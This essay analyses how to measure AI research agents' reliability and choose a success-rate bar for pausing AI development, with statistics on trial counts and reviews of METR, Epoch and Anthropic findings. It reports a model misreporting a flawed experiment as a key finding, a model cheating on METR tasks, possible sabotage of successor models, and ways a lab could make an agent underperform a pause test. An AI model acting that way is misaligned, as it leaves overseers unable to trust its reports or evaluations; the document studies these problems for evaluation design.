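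OpenAI's success rates and METR's time horizons both depend on knowing whether a task succeeded. This is hardest to judge in the parts of research that people still mostly do, such as choosing a direction. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply there because it needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgment in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

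The zero for evaluation design is striking because designing evaluations is part of AI research, and models already write most of the code for it. The result would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often METR's staff find each other's proposals useful. If they reject most human proposals too, the difference between people and models is smaller than it looks.

In a similar trial, Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

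The unaided success rate was zero, not 65 percent, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 percent |
| 97 percent | 54 percent |
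| 99 percent | 82 percent |

A model could therefore improve a great deal on Epoch's score while still rarely producing work that Epoch would accept. A few more points could then make it succeed often. The change would probably be less abrupt in practice, because real requirements aren't independent or equally hard. Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly meet the easier requirements first. For example, models can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into workable experiments.

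In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who checked only that the experiment ran and the agent wrote up a result could easily have counted it as a success.

The zero partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look incapable. A fixed list of tasks would show what share models had taken over.

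Epoch later tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores. Still, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Epoch researches AI rather than building models, so its results may not carry over to engineering at OpenAI or Anthropic.

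## How many trials would certify a high success rate?

OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, so no one needs statistics to see that they are not 99 percent reliable. Telling a 99 percent success rate from a 97 percent one is much harder, because agents at either rate pass almost every test. A pause rule with a high reliability bar would require enough trials to tell them apart.

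### Counting straight successes

The simplest test gives the agent *n* tasks and certifies it only if it completes them all. If the trials are independent and the agent's true success rate is *p*, it passes with probability *p*^*n*. Evaluators usually want 95 percent confidence, which means that an agent no better than the bar should pass at most 5 percent of the time:

*p*^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *p*

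For a bar of 90 percent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.105 = 28.4, so the agent needs 29 successes in a row. For high bars, the number of successes needed is close to three divided by the permitted failure rate. An evaluator can also allow one failure, which makes the chance of passing *p*^*n* + *n* × *p*^(*n* − 1) × (1 − *p*). Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes more trials.

| Reliability bar | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
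|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 | 22 |
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

By this standard, seven successes in ten attempts, as in the training program example, establish very little. An agent with a true success rate of 50 percent would succeed at least seven times in 17 percent of such ten-attempt tests, and an agent with a true rate of 80 percent would succeed seven times or fewer in 32 percent of them.

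Showing that an agent falls short of a required success rate can take far fewer trials than showing that it meets one. An agent that succeeds half the time fails five times in a row only 3 percent of the time, so five straight failures rule out a 50 percent success rate. If the required rate is 99 percent, one failure in five tasks is enough to rule it out, because an agent that good would complete all five 95 percent of the time.

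### Good agents usually fail the test

The no-failure test rarely certifies a bad agent, but it also rejects many good ones. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent exceeds a 90 percent bar, but it completes 29 tasks in a row only 23 percent of the time (0.95^29). The probability that a test passes an agent that meets the bar is called its *statistical power*.

| True success rate | Chance of passing the 29-trial test |
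|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 percent |
| 95 percent | 23 percent |
| 98 percent | 56 percent |
| 99 percent | 75 percent |

Allowing one failure in 46 trials raises the 95 percent agent's chance of passing to only 32 percent. To raise it to about 80 percent, the evaluator must run about 180 trials and allow up to 11 failures. At the higher bar, an agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has a 22 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes roughly 1,900 trials.

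People would also struggle to complete 299 trivial tasks without a mistake. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at such tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At that rate, a person would have a 5 to 22 percent chance of getting all 299 right.

A company's report that its agent "did not pass" a 99 percent test is weak evidence that the agent's success rate is below 99 percent, because the agent may have failed just one of 299 tasks.

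### Six runs can count as 1.4

These calculations assume independent trials, but evaluators often run the same task several times, as METR does with its six runs. To work out how many independent trials six runs are equivalent to, suppose that GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest.

The average success rate is 50 percent, so a single run of a randomly chosen task has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Part of this comes from differences between tasks, whose success rates are 1, 0 and 0.5:

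Between tasks: (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²) ÷ 3 = 0.167

The rest comes from luck within the mixed third of the tasks:

Within tasks: 0.25 ÷ 3 = 0.083

Repeating a task averages out luck but not the differences between tasks. With six runs, the variance is 0.167 + 0.083 ÷ 6 = 0.181, and 0.25 ÷ 0.181 = 1.4. Six runs of one task therefore carry as much information about the agent's overall success rate as 1.4 runs of different tasks. More runs of the same task cannot raise that figure above 1.5.

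The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, here 0.167 ÷ 0.25 = 0.67. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by running most of their agents 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test for assistants that use tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether they can combine facts from several documents. Across these ranges, six runs are equivalent to 1.2 to 2.4 independent trials, so the invented example is realistic.

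A small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. Because repeated runs of a task tended to give the same result (the intraclass correlation is about 0.66), the 1,024 runs are equivalent to about 180 independent trials. The agent had 103 and 97 successes in two separate sessions of 512 runs each. This shows only that it would score about the same on those tasks again, while a pause rule is about tasks in general.

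With a fixed number of runs, evaluators should use as many different tasks as they can. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68 percent lower than ten tasks run 40 times each. But they also recommend a simpler formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent, which would make the two designs look equally precise.

Repeating tasks is especially misleading when the required success rate is high. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks six times each and sees 300 successes, which seems enough to certify a 99 percent success rate. An agent that always fails 2 percent of tasks and always completes the rest would have a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) of getting this result, because the 50 tasks might include none that it fails. With 300 different tasks, its chance of completing them all would be 0.2 percent.

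Different tasks can also be too similar. METR's January 2026 suite has about 230 tasks, but they come from only about 80 families.

### Error bars on a perfect score

The usual way to report uncertainty does not work when an agent succeeds in every trial. The standard 95 percent error bar extends 1.96 × √(*p̂* × (1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*) on each side of *p̂*, the success rate measured over *n* trials. After 29 successes in 29 trials, *p̂* is 1 and the error bar has no width, as if the agent could never fail.

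Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated evaluations where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. For small tests, they recommend either the Wilson interval, a corrected formula that still works near 0 and 100 percent, or a simple Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval valid but wider than necessary.

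| Method | 95 percent interval after 29 successes in 29 trials |
|---|---|
| Standard formula | 100 to 100 percent |
| Exact | 88.1 to 100 percent |
| Wilson | 88.3 to 100 percent |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 88.4 to 99.9 percent |

The bottom three intervals start slightly below 90 percent even though the agent passed the 90 percent test. This is because each interval splits the 5 percent chance of error between its two ends, while the test puts all of it at the lower end.

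METR's method of resampling its results would not help either, because resampling results without failures only produces more results without failures. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampled intervals are also too narrow in small tests. When questions come in related groups, as METR's tasks do, even the standard formula's correction for groups isn't enough in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

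### What would 299 week-long tasks cost?

Certifying 99 percent reliability on 40-hour tasks takes 299 different tasks, and someone has to establish that they take a person 40 hours. If one person does each task, the human work comes to 299 × 40 = 11,960 hours. METR's original time horizons relied on a total of 2,529 hours, according to Kwa and colleagues.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, the timing alone would cost at least $598,000. At the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer, it would cost $1.7 million. The true figure would be higher, because often fewer than half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeed. If half the attempts fail and take as long as the successful ones, the cost doubles.

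Timing one person per task also gives only a rough measure of its length. METR found that 80 percent of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's estimated true length. Asking an expert to estimate the length was not much worse, with 80 percent of estimates within a factor of four. An evaluator with limited money should probably accept estimates and pay for more tasks, especially since ErnestScribbler's analysis found that uncertainty about human times widened the intervals around time horizons only slightly. However, experts might misjudge all the long tasks in the same direction, and adding more tasks would not correct that error.

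A company that trains frontier models could afford this, but it might struggle to find the people. Lee expects that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to spend several weeks on one task. Ten people working full-time would need about seven months to complete the 11,960 hours, and in that time the best time horizon would nearly quadruple if it kept growing at METR's latest doubling time. Evaluators could prepare the tasks in advance and reuse them for later models, provided nobody leaked them. Certifying a 99.9 percent success rate would take about 120,000 hours, or 60 working years.

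People may also have to judge results that software can't score. If each result took an expert an eight-hour day to check, 299 results would take another 2,392 hours.

### Why METR stops at 80 percent

METR has not published a 99% horizon, partly because of the number of tasks it would need. In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, almost the same as the 299 from the no-failure test. Evaluators would need to cover several ranges because they don't know beforehand which one contains the horizon. Eight ranges would take 2,400 tasks, about ten times as many as METR had.

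The tasks have to be diverse because an evaluator could otherwise leave out the kind of work the agent fails at. METR's results already depend heavily on a few tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 hours.

Broken tasks are an even greater problem, because even a perfect agent fails them.

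| Share of tasks that are broken | Chance that a perfect agent passes all 299 |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 97 percent |

Kwa therefore wants far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks to have such errors. This standard is demanding, since according to Lee about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors.

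Evaluators who examine every failure to find and discard broken tasks would have to check the successes just as carefully. If they examine only failures, they will miss the tasks that accept bad work, and the agent's success rate will look too high.

They would also have to decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR considered none of these figures robust. In a 299-task test that allows no failures, the scoring of one disputed run could decide the result.

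### Self-driving cars and aircraft software

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the no-failure formula to calculate that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

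That assumes perfect cars. If the cars' true death rate were 20 percent lower than human drivers', a test with 80 percent power to show that they were safer would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone. They recommend adding simulations and pilot studies, and adopting regulations that change as evidence comes in.

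Aircraft software has to meet a far higher standard. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

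A 99 percent bar for AI agents is much easier to test. On 40-hour tasks, it permits one failure per 4,000 hours of human work. This is closer to Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes, which are so much more frequent than deaths that their fleet could complete the no-failure test in a month. Evaluators can also run 299 copies of an agent at once, so the agent's running time hardly matters. Preparing the tasks and judging the results take longer. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking whether a program's answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

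They also asked whether developers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough for the ten-hour flight, but finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years. Similarly, an AI company that retrains its agent after each failure can count the old version's successes towards the new version only if the retraining broke nothing.

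### Getting by with fewer trials

An evaluator can save effort by stopping the 299-task test at the first failure. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time takes ten tasks on average to reach its first failure, but an agent that passes still has to complete all 299.

A *sequential test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, also saves trials on good agents. The evaluator keeps a running score and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. To tell an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time from one that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the evaluator adds ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 0.054 for each success and subtracts ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 0.693 for each failure. The agent passes if the score reaches 2.77 and fails if it falls to −1.56. With these limits, a 90 percent agent wrongly passes about 5 percent of the time, and a 95 percent agent wrongly fails about 20 percent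 of the time. Testing a 95 percent agent takes about 115 trials on average, compared with about 180 in the fixed test.

The evaluator has to choose the stopping rule in advance and limit retesting. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent passes the 29-trial test 4.7 percent of the time, but a company that could enter it ten times would have a 38 percent chance of passing at least once. Companies update their models often and could justify a retest after each update.

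Bayesian methods let evaluators count prior evidence toward the required number of successes. An evaluator who starts by considering every success rate equally likely saves almost no trials, because 95 percent certainty that the rate exceeds 99 percent still takes 298 straight successes. If the prior evidence is worth 200 successes, 98 more are enough. But an evaluator with that prior is already 87 percent sure before the test begins, and a regulator who doubts the prior evidence will not accept the result.

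*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, defends this approach for cars. Its writer had worked on a reanalysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem that examined how much test-driving adds to people's existing confidence in a car. People have some confidence before testing because "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions". The message also warns that developers still claim great safety on far too little evidence. The method is probably harder to justify for AI agents. Engineers can analyse a car's brakes separately, but nobody can yet inspect a neural network well enough to predict how often it will fail at a week of research. Results from an earlier model are some evidence, though the new one may fail in different ways.

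Shorter tasks cost less to run, and METR already includes them in the curve it uses to estimate success on longer ones. But failures on easy tasks can distort that curve considerably. In its March analysis, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. A 99% horizon would depend even more on such failures. Difficulty also doesn't rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch below 30 minutes, and an evaluator who extended it to five-hour tasks would expect far too few failures.

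Logs of real use contain far more tasks than any test suite. With 10,000 independent tasks and a measured success rate of 99 percent, the error bar would be only ±0.2 percentage points. But it would not account for mistakes in judging success. If the judge overlooked four out of five failures, an agent that succeeded on 95 percent of tasks would appear to succeed on 99 percent, and more data would only narrow the error bar around the wrong figure.

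People also choose which tasks enter the logs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how this undermined a study of programmers, some of whom refused to take part or left out work because they expected AI to speed it up. If researchers delegate 80 percent of their tasks and agents succeed at 99 percent of those, the logged success rate will be 99 percent. But if agents would succeed at only 60 percent of the tasks that people keep, the rate for all the work would be 91 percent.

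A lab could avoid this by drawing 299 tasks at random from everything its researchers plan to do, having an agent attempt each one without help, and paying outside experts to check the results. Nobody would have to invent the tasks, and most of them would be work the lab wanted done anyway. The task lengths would still be estimates, some tasks would prove impossible, and the researchers would have to leave the agents alone until they finished.

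## Which bar should trigger a pause?

Researchers can use statistics to establish whether an agent meets a bar, but not to choose which bar should trigger a pause. That choice depends on how much harm failures do in research, and on whether it would be worse to pause too early or too late.

### The case for a low bar

An agent that fails half the time could still do useful research, just as a researcher who tries ten ideas has a productive month if one of them speeds up training. Failures matter less when software can recognise a good result, because the lab can try again. Four independent tries would raise the chance of at least one success from 50 percent to 94 percent.

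Real agents gain less from retrying because they tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. With GPT-5's rough mix of tasks that it always, sometimes or never completes, four tries per task give a success rate of only 65 percent, and unlimited tries would raise it to 67 percent.

Retrying also requires a good judge. A checker might accept every good result but also one bad result in ten. If a lab keeps the first result this checker accepts, that result will be good 91 percent of the time when the agent succeeds on half of its attempts, but only 53 percent of the time when it succeeds on one in ten. The retry argument therefore supports a bar of 50 percent much better than one of 10 percent. It hardly applies to work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, so more attempts might only have produced more designs for them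 to reject.

A low bar also gives an earlier warning. AI could speed up research considerably while agents are still unreliable, a possibility METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking. Governments and companies would also need time to agree on a response. In a joint statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, signatories including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence warn that society may need "the option to buy time", and that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If agents reach 80 percent reliability about eight months after they reach 50 percent, setting the bar at 50 percent would give governments and companies about eight more months to negotiate.

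### The case for a high bar

Errors compound over long projects. An agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right completes only 37 percent of 100-step projects (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent, it completes 90 percent. An agent that needs a person to find and fix its mistakes every few days is not doing research by itself.

Someone who prefers a low bar could reply that the agent can retry each step. If software catches every error immediately, an agent that succeeds on half its attempts and gets up to ten tries per step completes the whole project 91 percent of the time, using about 200 attempts. But this assumes that the agent is capable of every step and that errors are visible when they happen. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the original error and the visible failure was two-thirds of the run.

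Checking also takes people's time. If a researcher needs eight hours to do a task and two to check a result, an agent that succeeds 50 percent of the time requires four hours of checking per success. At a 25 percent success rate, it requires eight, so the researcher might as well do the work. Even an agent that always succeeds requires two hours of checking per task until people trust it enough to stop. On this view, a high bar marks the point where people could reasonably stop checking.

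People may stop checking agents' work before the agents are reliable enough. Anthropic's reviewers already see only about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. A company under competitive pressure could let agents with a 90 percent success rate work unchecked because reviewing everything had become too slow. A pause rule that triggers at a 99 percent success rate would not prevent this.

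A false alarm would also do harm. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says it would slow or pause only if rival labs near the frontier verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would merely change who leads. A false alarm would make companies less likely to obey the next one. But a pause can be lifted after a few weeks of testing, whereas people might never regain control of AI systems once they had lost it. Someone who fears that an authoritarian state would take the lead during a pause could answer that this might be irreversible too.

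### Too early or too late?

Suppose officials agree that week-long tasks are the right length, but think AI research is equally likely to become dangerous when agents complete 50, 80 or 99 percent of them. On the earlier estimates, agents would reach 50 percent now, 80 percent in 8.4 months and 99 percent in 28 months.

| Bar in the rule | Average months too early | Average months too late |
|---|---|---|
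| 50 percent | 12.1 | 0 |
| 80 percent | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 99 percent | 0 | 15.9 |

If pausing a month too early is as bad as pausing a month too late, the 80 percent bar is best, with errors totaling 9.3 months. The 50 percent bar becomes best once pausing a month too late is more than twice as bad as pausing a month too early. The 99 percent bar is best only if pausing a month too late is less than half as bad.

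This result depends on the officials' equal odds. Someone confident that unreliable agents are harmless would choose a higher bar, even if they agreed with the officials about how bad it is to pause too early or too late. The calculation also treats every month alike. If the first month of uncontrolled research could do most of the damage, the case for a low bar is stronger than the table suggests. Most people who want an automatic pause probably think that pausing too late is more than twice as bad as pausing too early, so they should find a 99 percent bar hard to defend.

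### Who has to prove what?

A rule must also cover inconclusive test results. Suppose the bar is 80 percent, the agent is tested on 100 different tasks, and the confidence level is 95 percent. An evaluator can show that the agent is above the bar if it completes at least 87 tasks, and the company can show that it is below the bar if it completes at most 72. A score from 73 to 86 is inconclusive.

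The pause starts when the agent scores 87 if the evaluator has to prove that the agent is above the bar, but at 73 if the company has to prove that it is below. If success rates follow METR's logistic curve, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent's expected score would take about five and a half months to rise from 73 to 87. With 25 tasks, the evaluator would need 24 successes and the company would have to pause at 17, which would widen the gap to about 15 months.

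The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to support good tests. If the company can continue until someone proves that its agent has reached the bar, it benefits from having few tasks and noisy results. Requiring the company to prove that its agent is below the bar gives it a reason to pay for more tasks and give evaluators better access.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report shows that the difference matters in practice. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish this. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR instead based its agreement on its own evaluations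 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

A rule that required the company to prove its case from its own report would probably have made Anthropic pause, even though the reviewer thought the model safe. If the reviewer had to prove danger instead, Anthropic could have continued regardless of the survey's quality. A mistaken pause is easier to correct, since Anthropic could have run a better survey or commissioned METR's tests before the deadline.

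### Measuring the speed of research

Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up research, which avoids having to choose a reliability bar.

The speed-up from AI is hard to measure, even for individuals. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) no longer trusted their comparison of programmers working with and without AI, partly because some programmers refused to work without it, which probably made the speed-up look too small. The recorded time per task was also unreliable for people running several agents at once.

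METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the study compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how fast either group would have been without AI.

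METR's assessment of Anthropic instead looked at the pace of the whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, so it relied on records of their performance.

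METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

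The METR team was not unanimous, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check this finding.

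### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests a different cause for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's rate of progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Agents were not yet good enough to explain that jump. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same benefit from the same kind of training, only later.

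This is a serious objection because it explains both jumps with one cause. METR's account partly allows for it, since it also holds that AI wasn't the main cause at first. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has contributed much of the speed-up and concludes that a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't yet prevented large gains. A shortage could still prevent them later.

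Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers far more than twofold. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four with no extra growth in compute means algorithms have to contribute three. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally to research, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more labour as easy ideas run out, which brings the rough estimate to tenfold.

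A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher does everything, including thinking and talking to colleagues, ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up similarly, as one where a company would be just as happy if it had no AI but its staff could do four hours' work in every hour.

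In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra notes that this agrees with the tenfold estimate, but METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In an earlier METR survey (2026), participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI but only a 1.4-to-2-fold gain in the value of their work.

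Lines of code are not much better. Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated in July that the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

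### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, because METR found that progress has roughly doubled and that AI is probably the main cause. Anthropic has told investors only that it may cross the threshold soon.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. After METR published its assessment, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that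 many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

The two sides are therefore arguing about a small difference in a very uncertain number, and the choice of baseline could decide which side is right. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared the past year with a 19-month average that may have included a slow stretch. If the fastest earlier rate was 20 percent above that average, METR's ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. But Anthropic's policy also counts acceleration the company expects, so a ratio of 1.9 that is still rising could be enough.

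Cotra's reading is plausible, but the public evidence establishes neither it nor Anthropic's August position. If Anthropic had to prove that it was below a factor of two, or METR had to prove the opposite, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 would not be enough.

### Faster research with people still involved

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". A pause rule based on unaided success could therefore allow development to continue when a rule based on speed would stop it.

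This combination is possible. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 40 hours: 32 for coding and running experiments, and eight for deciding what to try and interpreting the results. Agents now do the coding and run the experiments, but the researcher spends two hours correcting them. The project takes ten hours of the researcher's time instead of 40, a fourfold speed-up even with many interventions. If the agents never needed correction, the speed-up would rise only to fivefold (40 ÷ 8). For a tenfold speed-up, they would also have to do half of the deciding and interpreting.

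Which measure matters more depends on the danger. If safety research and regulation can't keep up with new models, a faster pace is dangerous no matter how often researchers correct their agents. If a model might sabotage its successor, interventions matter because each gives someone a chance to notice the sabotage, although a person who approves everything quickly will notice little.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes a test that combines speed and autonomy. AI research would count as fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. Cotra calls that percentage "pretty arbitrary" and warns that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple a forecaster's median estimate of the time until it arrives. No company will run this experiment, but a company could leave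 agents alone with one area of research for a month and compare their results with a staffed team's.

A trigger based on the speed of progress would also be slow. METR needed eleven weeks and a year of progress data, including data on unreleased models, to assess that speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a single jump, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the progress seen in public models alone. A company could also slow its measured progress temporarily by moving compute to other work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway.

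### A sample rule

A rule based on success rates could say that a lab must stop training more capable models unless it can show that its best agent completes fewer than half of week-long research tasks alone. The details might look like this:

| Term | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Agent | The strongest model that any employee uses for research, released or not |
| Task set | 100 different tasks that the assessor draws at random from the lab's planned research |
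| Length | 30 to 50 hours for a skilled person new to the project, as estimated by two outside engineers |
| Success rate | 50 percent, as judged by outside experts; the agent may retry but must submit one result |
| Permitted interventions | No corrections, hints or restarts; approvals don't count as help; the answer to every question is "use your judgment" |
| Cost limit | No more than a person would cost, with computing at public prices |
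| Confidence level | 95 percent, with the burden of proof on the lab |
| Assessor | An outside body that all the labs fund jointly, with full access and a duty to report to a regulator |

The lab could keep training if the agent completed at most 41 of the 100 tasks. Letting the agent retry but submit only one result settles part of the argument about retries, because extra attempts then help only if the agent can recognise the right one.

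The choice of tasks would matter more than the choice between a 50 and an 80 percent success rate. On METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra would complete about half and trigger the pause. OpenAI's sample uses real planned work, and extending the curve from its October success rates to 40-hour tasks gives only about 13 successes in 100. A bar based on that sample would probably not trigger a pause yet.

A lab that wanted to avoid a pause would need its agent to fail the test, and it could arrange this in many ways. If approvals counted as help, the lab could disqualify every success by requiring an engineer to click "approve" once per task, so the sample rule ignores approvals. But the lab could still train the agent to stop at every difficult choice and resume only when someone gives a definite answer, not when told "use your judgment". To detect this, the assessor would have to compare the agent's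 behaviour in the test with the logs of its ordinary work.

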